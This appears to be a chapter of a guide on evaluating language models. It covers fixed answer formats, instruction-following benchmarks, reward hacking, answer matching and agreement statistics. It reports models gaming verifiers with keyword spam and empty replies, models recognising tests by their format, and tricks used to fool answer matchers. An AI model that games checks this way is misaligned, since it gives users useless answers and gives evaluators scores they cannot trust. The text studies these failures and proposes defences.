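In a study of a model's own opinions, the content that fixed answers leave out may be the main finding. If a model would normally argue both sides, its forced answer shows only what it does when it has to pick one. That is useful to know if software will make it pick one, but it reveals little about the essay a student would get from the same model. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend using tests that resemble how people will use the model and limiting claims to the setting tested. An example of such a claim is "The model agreed with 40 of the 62 statements when told to choose an option," rather than "The model is left-wing."

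## How models satisfy the wording without doing the task

Suppose a patient has burned her hand, and the clinic asks a model for advice and tells it to "use the word 'water' at least three times." The reply "Water. Water. Water." passes the verifier. Text that contains the required words and little else is *keyword spam*.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) shows the output of a model that had learned to put rules such as required keywords ahead of the task. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its price to earn the most profit, which takes a few lines of algebra to work out. It also demanded at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, five uses of "interview", and the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The output shown consists only of the five keywords in bold, repeated over and over.

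Models come to satisfy the wording without doing the task in three main ways:

- A model may sacrifice the quality of a single reply to meet a constraint that it finds hard to combine with a good answer.
- Developers may tune a model to a published list of constraints, so that it does well on those and worse on others.
- Developers may use the verifier's verdict as the reward in training, so that any kind of reply that passes becomes more common.

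### A test with unfamiliar constraints

IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction have been public since 2023, so developers can train on them. Pyatkin and colleagues note that many developers describe in their technical reports how they improve their models' ability to follow such instructions, usually by generating training data. The Nemotron-4 340B report, for example, describes combining instructions with IFEval's own constraints.

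The researchers built IFBench to find out whether models had learned to follow rules in general. It has 58 new constraints, some suggested by language model users and others written to test basic skills such as counting and copying. The researchers kept only constraints that a short program could check, and added them to previously unreleased requests from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. People then checked that each constraint suited its request, which left 300 prompts.

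Some of the constraints are much stranger than IFEval's. One requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, and another requires two statements for every question. Others are harder versions of familiar constraints, such as a keyword that must appear at a given position in a given sentence, or a fixed answer set with no explanation allowed.

Models scored far lower on IFBench than on IFEval. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-4.1 at 87.0% on IFEval and 37.2% on IFBench, and o3 at 91.6% and 67.8%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they learned its particular constraints instead of how to follow constraints in general.

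The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult constraints. A model that had never seen either test would probably do worse at writing ten palindromes than at avoiding commas. One of their training experiments is more convincing. They trained a model on IFEval's own constraints but changed the numbers, for instance using limits of 20 to 40 sentences where the test used 1 to 20. The model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's own ranges, so part of what it learned was tied to particular numbers. Dong and colleagues found similar evidence when they slightly reworded IFEval's tasks and scores fell.

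Scores on IFBench have since risen. In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%. The 0.4-point lead equals about one prompt in 300 and is smaller than each score's standard error of about 2 points.

The IFBench ranking doesn't follow general ability. In May 2026, Ai2 reported 75.9% for GPT-5.5 but between 54.3% and 58.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, although Opus was near the top of Artificial Analysis' general index. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that developers concentrate on coding and tool use, and that training on those skills rarely improves the skill IFBench tests. But a model can also score low because it prioritizes the user's request over an awkward constraint, and the score doesn't show which explanation applies. Artificial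 Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* now describes a main index of nine tests, which doesn't include IFBench.

### Training on the verifier's verdict

Pyatkin and colleagues also used verifiers to train models. Their method is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program rewards some of a model's outputs and the training makes similar outputs more likely. It works as follows:

1. The researchers take an ordinary request and add up to six constraints that a program can check.
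2. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, 16 in their experiments.
3. The verifiers check each reply, and the reply earns a reward for each constraint it meets.
4. The training program compares each reward with the others in the group, then adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded replies more likely and the others less likely.

The comparison in the last step gives each reply an *advantage*:

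advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the clinic trains a model this way on the question about the burn. The reply must use "water" at least three times and contain no commas, and the reward is the share of these two constraints it meets. Here are four possible replies.

| Reply | Constraints met | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes, then cover it with cling film." | 0 of 2 | −1.4 |
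| "Run cool water over it. Keep the water running for 20 minutes, and avoid iced water." | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| "Cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes." | 1 of 2 | 0 |
| "Water water water." | 2 of 2 | +1.4 |

The training makes the spam more likely and the fullest advice less likely. A reply that gave good advice and met both constraints would earn only the same reward as the spam, and the model may rarely write one.

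Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model earns more reward without getting better at what the reward was supposed to measure. Pyatkin and colleagues saw both real learning and signs of reward hacking when they trained Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had already been through *preference tuning* (training on pairs of replies, one preferred to the other).

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
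| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (a model judge compares replies to general requests) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.7 | 66.4 |

The training used none of IFBench's constraints, so the model's 19-point gain there shows that it learned more than a fixed list of constraints. But it lost more than a third of its AlpacaEval score, so the researchers understate the harm to performance on other tests when they call it slight.

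GPT-4.1 also rated how well the replies to the IFEval and IFBench prompts answered the original requests, without being shown the constraints. The trained model followed the constraints better than the original model did, but its replies got lower ratings on both tests.

### Quality lost to the constraint

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, looked for the same trade-off in leading models. They measured constraint satisfaction with IFBench's verifiers. To measure quality, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate each reply from 1 to 10 as an answer to the request, then averaged the three ratings.

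Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give lower-quality answers. In a follow-up comparison, all the models got high ratings when the requests had no constraints, so the lower quality wasn't because some models were worse at answering questions. Ratings fell once the researchers added the constraints, and they fell most for the models that satisfied the most constraints.

In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro explained its answer well when it received the request alone, and the judges gave the reply 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The verifier gave this reply full marks, but the judges gave it 2.00.

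Some of the loss of quality comes from the test itself. Two of IFBench's constraints rule out answering the request, and another forbids any explanation, so a reply that fully complies with one of them must get a low rating as an answer to the original request. Other constraints, such as the one about the alphabet, make good prose nearly impossible. The correlation between high constraint satisfaction and low quality therefore partly reflects models following the instructions as intended. But this doesn't justify a reply like "No. 0 1 2 3 4", because a model can easily include five numbers in a proper explanation.

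Yoon and colleagues then looked at OLMo 3, a family of open models whose developers published versions from several stages of training. In all three pairs they compared, the version after reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers than the preference-tuned version before it. The reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so the comparison can't show that the verifier rewards caused the decline.

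Their own training runs come closer to showing this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking mode, and Tülu 3 8B, on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. The only task reward came from the verifiers. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Quality, now rated by GPT-5.6 Sol alone, fell in all five cases, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96.

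Meeting more constraints does not fully explain the drop in quality, because quality also fell on prompts where the model had already met the constraint before training. The average fall was 2.05 points when the model had failed the constraint before training and passed it afterwards, and 1.26 points when it had passed both times. For example, one prompt asked for an explanation of some computer code without using any word more than five times. Before training, the model wrote a short explanation that passed the verifier and scored 7 out of 10. After training, it wrote only the word "config", which also passed but scored 1.

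Another prompt asked for definitions of four musical terms, in a list with "!?!?" instead of bullet points. The trained model listed the terms with the right symbols but didn't define them.

Constraints on individual words were the hardest for the original models, and they showed both the largest gain in satisfaction and the largest loss of quality after training. The replies also became much shorter. Pyatkin and colleagues had reported that training raised Tülu 3 8B's success on IFBench's word constraints from 7.0% to 48.1%. The newer results suggest that some of that gain came from leaving out most of the answer.

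### A reward for staying close to an ordinary answer

Yoon and colleagues propose a correction that they call CALIF. It starts from Bayes' rule. If *x* is the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the reply, then

*P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = *P*(*c* | *y*, *x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*) / *P*(*c* | *x*).

The left side is the probability of the reply given the full prompt. On the right, *P*(*c* | *y*, *x*) is the probability that the reply meets the constraints, which the verifier checks. *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the reply if the user had made the same request without constraints. The denominator is the same for every reply, so it doesn't affect which one is best. A reward based only on the verifier leaves out *P*(*y* | *x*), so it gives spam and advice the same score if both meet the constraints.

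The original model, as it was before training, can supply an estimate of the missing term. The program shows it the request without the constraints and calculates how probable each token of the reply would be. It then averages the logarithms of those probabilities:

*ℓ*(*y*) = (1/number of tokens) × (sum of log *P*(token | request, earlier tokens)).

An average log probability of −1.5 means a typical token probability of about 22%. Keyword spam scores far lower, because a model would almost never write it in response to an ordinary question.

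Rewarding replies for having a high *ℓ* leads to a different kind of reward hacking. A repeated sentence is very predictable, so repetition raises *ℓ*. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-1.7B this way, its average reply grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, most of it repetition, and its quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 it reached with the verifier's reward alone.

CALIF therefore rewards replies whose *ℓ* falls within a range. Before training starts, the original model writes one reply to the request with the constraints and one to the request without them. The program calculates *ℓ* for both, always using the request alone. The first value, *ℓ*₀, is the lower limit, and the second, *ℓ*₁, is the upper limit. If *v* is the share of constraints that a new reply meets, its reward is

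- *v*, if *ℓ* is below *ℓ*₀;
- *v* + 0.1, if *ℓ* is between *ℓ*₀ and *ℓ*₁ and the reply meets at least one constraint;
- 0, if *ℓ* is above *ℓ*₁.

If *ℓ*₀ is higher than *ℓ*₁, no reply can earn the bonus, and the reward is *v* up to *ℓ*₁ and 0 above it.

Suppose the limits for the question about the burn are −1.8 and −1.0. With invented values of *ℓ*, the rewards might be as follows.

| Reply | *ℓ* | Constraints met | Reward |
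|---|---|---|---|
| "Water water water." | −6.0 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 |
| "Run cool water over it for 20 minutes. Tap water is fine but avoid iced water." | −1.4 | 2 of 2 | 1.1 |
| "Put it under water. Put it under water. Put it under water." | −0.4 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| "Hold the burn under cool running water for 20 minutes, then cover it with cling film." | −1.1 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

The spam still gets almost as much reward as the good advice. But the training program divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in advantage. If all four replies met the constraints, and two got a reward of 1.0 and two got 1.1, their advantages would be −1 and +1. The bonus therefore has the most effect once the model has learned to satisfy the constraints.

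Across the five models, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 34.64% and left quality almost unchanged (4.51 before training, 4.59 after). The table shows the effect of each part of the method on Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average *ℓ* | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
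| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, spam also gets the bonus, and the results are similar to using the verifier alone. Without the upper limit, replies become longer and more predictable, and quality falls somewhat.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the researchers also tested whether a larger penalty would have the same effect. It restored Qwen3-1.7B's quality to 3.98 but left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, barely higher than before training.

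CALIF also helped with constraints that a program can't check. On three tests in which model judges apply checklists, models trained with CALIF beat the originals in 40 of 45 comparisons, compared with only 14 for models trained on the verifier alone.

CALIF kept less than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction that the verifier's reward produced. That loss matters less if many of the lost successes were replies like "config", which would be useless to a clinic. The method also assumes that the original model already answers requests well. It keeps new replies close to the old ones, so it gives little incentive to improve mediocre answers. The largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether CALIF would help a leading model.

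### Other countermeasures

The simplest defence against tuning to a known list is to test with constraints that developers haven't seen. The clinic could write twenty of its own and keep them private. IFBench's constraints no longer have this advantage because they have been public since 2025. New constraints also don't protect against spam. Yoon and colleagues trained models without using IFBench's constraints, yet the models satisfied more of them by giving worse answers.

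Detecting replies that satisfy a constraint without doing the task requires a separate score for quality. Evaluators should also count how many replies pass both checks, because the two averages don't determine that number. If 80 of 100 replies meet the constraint and 70 give good answers, anywhere from 50 to 70 do both. Evaluators can also send the same requests without the constraint to see how much better the answers are. The person or model judging quality should know about the constraint, or they may penalize a reply for being short when the constraint required it.

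Developers can also add quality to the training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues used a *preference model*, which predicts how much people would like a reply. If *V* is the verifier's reward and *S* the preference model's score, the combined reward is

- *V* + 1, if *V* is above 0 and *S* is above 7;
- *V* − 0.5, if *V* is above 0 and *S* is 7 or lower;
- *V*, if *V* is 0 or lower.

The researchers chose 7 because it was close to the preference model's average score. If meeting the constraint is worth 1 point, a good reply that meets it earns 2, spam earns 0.5, and good advice that misses it earns 0. Spam still beats good advice that misses the constraint, but by less than before.

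With this reward, Tülu 3 8B scored 31.6 on AlpacaEval, close to its original 33.5. It scored 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. The researchers describe its instruction-following performance as slightly lower, but its gain on IFBench was only 4.5 points, compared with 19.1 from the verifier's reward alone.

A model judge can replace the preference model. Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF against a bonus for replies that a judge rated above its average rating. The judge was either the original model or the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B.

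| Model and reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, CALIF | 29.78% | 5.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B, original model as judge | 28.11% | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B, larger judge | 26.89% | 5.43 |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking, CALIF | 43.33% | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking, original model as judge | 39.33% | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B with thinking, larger judge | 41.00% | 5.32 |

Training with the larger judge produced the best answers for both models, and training with CALIF satisfied the most constraints. The quality scores may favour the models trained with judges, since the training judges and the final judge used the same prompt. CALIF takes less computation because it doesn't need a judge to rate every reply during training.

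Guo and colleagues instead have a language model check whether each reply fulfils the intention behind the instruction. In the burn example, the model would check whether the reply tells the patient how to treat the burn. This addresses spam directly but requires running another model throughout training.

A more detailed version of the same idea gives the judge a checklist, or *rubric*. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, each item is worth positive or negative points, and a model judge decides whether the reply satisfies it. Training with these rewards, and showing the model parts of the rubric early on, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on a set of health conversations from 23.4 to 56.4, its IFEval score from 71.0 to 75.3, and its IFBench score from 26.8 to 31.0. The gains on IFEval and IFBench are much smaller than those from verifier rewards, but they didn't make the content of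 the replies worse.

Models can also game checklists. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, list "hackable" items among nine ways a rubric can fail. They examined 60 expert-written rubrics for office work and computer tasks, and had a panel of five experts, all simulated by GPT-5.5, decide which items were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics they could score this way, the less essential items tended to carry more points.

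They also calculated how much of the total score a reply could keep if it failed one essential item and satisfied everything else. In the worst case for each rubric, the average was 95%. In the clinic's case, a reply about crushing chest pain could be polite, clear and well organised, omit the advice to call 999, and still score 95%. The clinic can prevent this by automatically failing any reply that misses such an item.

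### When gaming gains little

Some scoring methods are harder to game than a keyword count. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that their company, Acuity Insights, built to score students' short written answers. Each question describes a difficult situation, such as two friends disagreeing over a group project. Language models identify features of each answer, such as ways of resolving the conflict, and a statistical formula turns those features into a score from 1 to 5.

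The researchers took 545 real answers, added text to them in four ways, and scored them again. They measured each change as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small.

| Text added to the answer | Average score | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | – |
| A copy of the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill that the question assesses | 3.09 | −0.01 |
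| A restatement of the situation | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock sentence promising a respectful, non-judgmental approach | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Naming the skill, the closest of these tricks to keyword spam, had no effect on the score. The stock sentence raised it by only 0.17 points. Copying the answer lowered the score, whereas Ravindran and Choi had found that copying raised scores from an older kind of automated system by 0.93 on a scale of 1 to 6. The new system also gave very low scores to answers to a different question.

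These results are encouraging for evaluators who use language models to score content, but they don't show that verifiers are safe, because this system didn't search for required words. The researchers also tried only one stock sentence, which they chose in advance. Reinforcement learning lets a model try many thousands of replies and favor the ones that score highest, so it's much more likely to find a weakness. The average effect was small, but the stock sentence narrowed the spread of scores from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that it helped weak answers more than strong ones.

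### Recognising a test by its format

A fixed answer format may also indicate to a model that the prompt is a test, since patients rarely end a message with four lettered options and "Reply with exactly one letter only". A model that detects this might behave differently than it would with a real patient.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models to distinguish test conversations from conversations in real use. A model's score was the chance that it rated a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study, and 24 of the 37 models did better than chance.

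Much of this ability depended on format. The best score fell to 0.622 on a set of 5,733 prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked like casual chat. Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, both about the same as guessing. These two models classified almost anything in a benchmark's format as a test, including real requests.

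Models' internal activity may contain more information about the context than their answers do. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on this activity, and these could still tell test prompts from others after rewording had made the models' own answers unreliable. But Devbunova, whose prompts they used, found that such classifiers mostly track format too, unless the training examples separate format from purpose.

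Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Nayan and colleagues sent 35 models harmful requests and varied the description of the situation. According to a model judge, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. They complied with 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and with 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. If the models were behaving well only for the examiner, the claim that the situation was real should have made them comply more often, but it made them slightly more cautious than the mention of a grader did. (A keyword rule applied to the same replies missed nearly all of this. It found a significant effect in 1 of 140 comparisons, while the judge found one in 21.)

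None of this shows deliberate deception, which would require a model to represent the evaluator's purpose and mislead the evaluator to further an aim of its own. A model can associate lettered options with tests, just as it associates "Dear Sir" with letters, without any such aim. Keyword spam doesn't require an intention to deceive either, since training that rewards replies that the verifier accepts makes those replies more common, whatever produced them. Replies like "config" would also be poor attempts at deception, because any reader can see that they don't answer the question.

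The format may still affect the model's advice, so the clinic should include some test messages with no options, marker or keyword and check whether the model gives the same advice.

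## Scoring free answers instead, and checking one method against the other

Many of the problems with fixed wording disappear if the model answers in its own words and a second system turns the reply into a score. The second system can be a language model, a small trained classifier or a set of rules, and each makes its own mistakes. An evaluator can collect both fixed and free answers to the same questions and check one method against the other.

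### Answer matching

When a question has a known answer, the second system only has to decide whether the reply means the same thing. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, call this *answer matching*. It has three steps:

1. The evaluator asks the question without listing any options.
2. The model replies in its own words.
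3. A second model, the *matcher*, reads the question, the reply and a reference answer, and decides whether the reply matches the reference.

Suppose the clinic asks how long to hold a burn under running water, and the reference answer is "20 minutes". A matcher should accept "a third of an hour", and doing so requires no knowledge of first aid. A model judge without a reference answer has to work out the right answer itself.

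Answer matching also removes the clues that a list of options can contain. To measure how much those clues help, Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, then tested it on options from questions that weren't in its training data.

| Test | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |
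| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

If the model recognises a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among *m* options, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*. That makes *k* about 19% for MMLU and 34% for MMLU-Pro, so the extra wrong options in MMLU-Pro seem to have made the right one easier to spot. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when a gas expands. The correct answer is 0, the only one of the ten options without a unit. Gemma 3 27B answered 2.89 J/K when asked the same question without options.

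These figures show only how much such clues could raise a score. Qwen3-4B was trained specifically to find them, and without that training it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can also see the question may not use the clues at all.

### How well matching agrees with human graders

Chandak and colleagues first tested their method on the hardest level of MATH, where a program can check free answers reliably. They used Scott's π to measure how well each method's verdicts on Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the program's. Scott's π is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

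| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Matcher, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.98 |
| Matcher, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judge without the reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
| Model marks each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Program picks the most probable option | 0.07 |

The comparison is less fair to multiple choice than it looks. The matcher grades the same reply that the program graded, but the last three methods need the model to attempt the problem again in another form, so some of their disagreement comes from the model getting different problems right on different attempts. The comparison between the matcher and the judge is fair because both read the same reply, and the reference answer made a large difference in that comparison.

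The fourth row also shows why evaluators should compare verdicts question by question. Marking options separately put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the matcher's 52%, but the two methods often gave credit for different problems.

For tests that a program can't check, two of the researchers graded about 800 replies each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer, which left 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. On these, the small Qwen3-4B agreed with a human grader almost as well as the two humans agreed with each other, and larger matchers did as well as the humans. Judges without a reference answer did worse. More than 80% of the strongest judge's errors were wrong answers marked as right.

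The result is limited because this filtering removed more than half the questions, and law, psychology and history lost the most. Matching works well only on suitable questions, which excludes many existing multiple-choice questions.

Chandak and colleagues also compared the cost of testing 17 models. Answer matching with DeepSeek-V3 cost no more than multiple choice, and with the smaller Llama 4 Scout it cost less. This is because models wrote longer replies when they were given options. They usually solved the problem first, and if their answer wasn't listed, they tried again or went through the options one by one. The clinic wouldn't save money this way if it told the model to reply with a single word.

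The earlier study didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher, but Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) did in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*. They told models to pad their answers, to offer several answers when unsure, or to give the right answer and then contradict it. These tricks usually lowered the score. The exception was Gemma 2 2B, the smallest matcher, which gave much higher scores than the others and sometimes accepted every answer in a group of questions. Because the tricks were fixed in advance, the results don't show what tricks a model would find if developers trained it on a matcher's verdicts.

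### Cheaper ways to map a reply

A matcher can be a classifier rather than a model that writes text. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues built one, BERT-as-a-Judge, with 210 million parameters. They trained it on about a million examples, each with a question, a reply, a reference answer and a verdict from a much larger model judge. It takes about a fifth of a second per reply on a laptop processor.

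They compared it with rules that extract the answer after "Final answer:". Extraction failed most often on mathematics, where parsing failed for more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's replies and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. On multiple-choice questions and questions about a passage, medium-sized and large models often had almost no parse failures. The table shows how often three methods agreed with the large judge.

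| Type of question | Extraction only | Extraction, then BERT-as-a-Judge if parsing fails | BERT-as-a-Judge only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Questions about a passage | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

Using the classifier only for parse failures saves computation but recovers less than half of the lost agreement, because many errors occur in replies that the extractor could parse. Several benchmarks work this way. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) sends a multiple-choice reply to a model judge only if pattern matching fails. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) also sends the judge replies that contain conflicting answers, which should catch more of the errors. Its scores matched human labels on about 95% of a sample of 200 replies.

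The results somewhat overstate how well BERT-as-a-Judge performs, because it was trained on labels from the same large judge whose verdicts were treated as correct. Judges without this training could not learn the patterns in the large judge's verdicts. But the large judge rarely disagreed with human readers, so BERT-as-a-Judge's advantage over extraction is real.

A questionnaire has no reference answer to compare a reply with, so the mapper has to decide which option the reply chose. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) compared four small trained classifiers with a simple rule. The rule splits each option into words and gives the option a fraction of a point for each of its words that appears in the reply. The option with the most points wins, and a tie or no matches counts as "none". With the clinic's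 labels, "This is ROUTINE, not URGENT" would be a tie, and "Go to hospital now" would match neither label.

The rule still mapped more replies correctly than the best classifier on each set: 96% against 90% on a psychological questionnaire, 90% against 88% on ARC's science questions, and 74% against 65% on MMLU-Pro.

However, the models had seen the options, so their replies usually repeated an option's wording. The annotators also labelled a reply "none" if it only paraphrased an option, which favours a rule that matches words. The study therefore supports simple rules for tidying up replies that almost follow the format, but it provides little evidence about advice that a model writes without seeing any labels. *Using Large Language Models for Coding German Open-Ended Survey Responses* tested language models on the harder task of classifying free text, using people's reasons for taking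 part in surveys. Performance varied greatly, and only a fine-tuned model was satisfactory.

### New errors from the mapper

With a mapper, the score depends on a second model as well as the one being tested. Suppose a matcher rejects 2% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. If the true accuracy is *p*, the measured accuracy is

0.98*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*).

Two models with true scores of 50% and 70% would get 54% and 71.6%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 17.6. If the matcher makes more errors on one model's style than on another's, it could also rank them in the wrong order. Chandak and colleagues found no significant changes in ranking when they swapped between three matchers, but Gemma 2 2B inflated scores, so not every small model is safe to use as a matcher.

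The wording of the mapper's prompt matters too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each chose the better of two replies under two prompts with the same meaning. The reply the model usually preferred was the same under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions for GPT-4o-mini and on 7 for GPT-4.1-mini. The sample is very small, and choosing the better reply is harder than matching a reference. Still, *JudgeSense* (2026) is right that an evaluator who uses a judge to make scores less sensitive to prompts should measure the judge's own sensitivity to prompts.

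Another problem is that a company can replace the model behind a name, and then last year's scores can't be compared with this year's. The clinic can avoid this by keeping a copy of an open-weight matcher and its exact prompt. It should also save the replies so that it can rescore them all if it ever changes the matcher.

### Hand labels and Cohen's kappa

The clinic can test a fixed-format evaluation with free answers and human readers before relying on it. The clinic should start by having two doctors independently label a random sample of replies, without seeing the program's labels.

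The doctors need rules for unclear replies. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) sorts answers into eight classes between exact and contradictory, including partial answers and answers that add something wrong to a correct statement. Replies from three language models fell into all eight. The clinic's most important rule is probably the one for labelling conditional advice, such as "come in today if the pain returns, otherwise book an appointment".

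Suppose the doctors settle on labels for 200 replies, and the clinic compares them with the program's.

| | Doctors: URGENT | Doctors: other label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program: URGENT | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Program: other label | 12 | 164 | 176 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

They agree on 182 of the 200 replies, or 91%. That sounds good, but a program that never chose URGENT would agree on 170, or 85%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ:

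κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

To get *P*ₑ, the clinic assumes that the program and the doctors choose labels independently but keep their overall rates. The program chooses URGENT 12% of the time and the doctors 15%, so

*P*ₑ = 0.12 × 0.15 + 0.88 × 0.85 = 0.766.

Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.766)/(1 − 0.766) = 0.62, which means the program achieved 62% of the possible improvement over chance. For the program that never chooses URGENT, *P*ₒ and *P*ₑ are both 0.85, so kappa is 0.

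With 200 replies, the standard error of this kappa is about 0.09, so the true value could easily be 0.5 or 0.7. The clinic should also compute kappa between the two doctors' original labels, since a program is unlikely to agree with doctors much better than they agree with each other.

Chandak and colleagues prefer Scott's π because kappa can rise when two graders use a label at different rates, even though that difference should count against them. Scott's π avoids this by computing chance agreement from the average of the two rates. In this example π is 0.61, so the choice hardly matters. The most worrying result in the table is that the program missed 12 of the 30 replies that the doctors read as URGENT, which neither figure shows.

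### A free-answer version of the same test

Good agreement with the doctors shows that the program reads replies correctly, but the format may still have changed the model's advice. To test for this, the clinic sends the same messages without any labels and has the doctors, or a mapper they have checked, label the free replies. It then counts how many messages got a different label.

Some labels will change by chance, so the clinic should also run the fixed version twice. If 12% of labels differ between the two versions and 10% differ between two runs of the same version, the format probably has little effect. For questionnaires, the toolkit *QSTN* (2025) can put the same questions in fixed and free formats.

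Fraile Navarro and colleagues looked at how models answered the four cases behind a triage benchmark's headline result. The models recommended less urgent care than the benchmark required in 21% of replies when they had to pick a letter, and in 50% when they answered the same messages freely. In every free-text miss, the model recommended same-day care, which counted as one step below the emergency department, and most of these replies were conditional plans that depended on the patient's next message. Much of the gap may therefore come from reducing such plans to one category rather than from worse advice. The researchers recommend reporting both versions, along with how often the people or models labelling the free text disagreed.

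Free answers aren't always the better standard, either. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, had ten open-weight models predict how particular people had answered political surveys, and checked the predictions against the real answers. On all three sets of voting data, restricting the models to the listed options did slightly better than letting them write freely and then classifying the text, but it did slightly worse on a survey of social attitudes. Both methods did better than reading the probability of the first token.

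### Rewording the test and reading what passes

Next, the clinic changes words that shouldn't matter. It can replace URGENT with "see today", list the labels in another order, or require "999" instead of "ambulance" in both the prompt and the verifier. If the models' scores or ranking change a lot, the result depends on the wording.

The extractor may be the cause when rankings change with the wording of the prompt. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared models' rankings under different prompt wordings for ARC's harder questions. The average correlation between the rankings of open models was 0.30 with rigid extraction and 0.92 with a model judge, so most of the instability came from the scoring. Ahnert and colleagues tested whether answers stayed the same when the options changed in order or labelling. The largest models' answers were about equally stable with restricted options and with free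 text. A version of kappa for several raters was 0.74 with restricted options and 0.76 with free text, but 0.27 with first-token probabilities.

Finally, someone should read a random sample of the replies that passed. This can reveal keyword spam, negated keywords and correct labels with dangerous advice, none of which show up in the score. If a doctor reads 60 passing replies and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad replies could still be about 5%, because at that rate 60 good replies in a row would occur with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A clinic that wants to rule out a rate of 1% needs to read about 300.

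### When no answer is right

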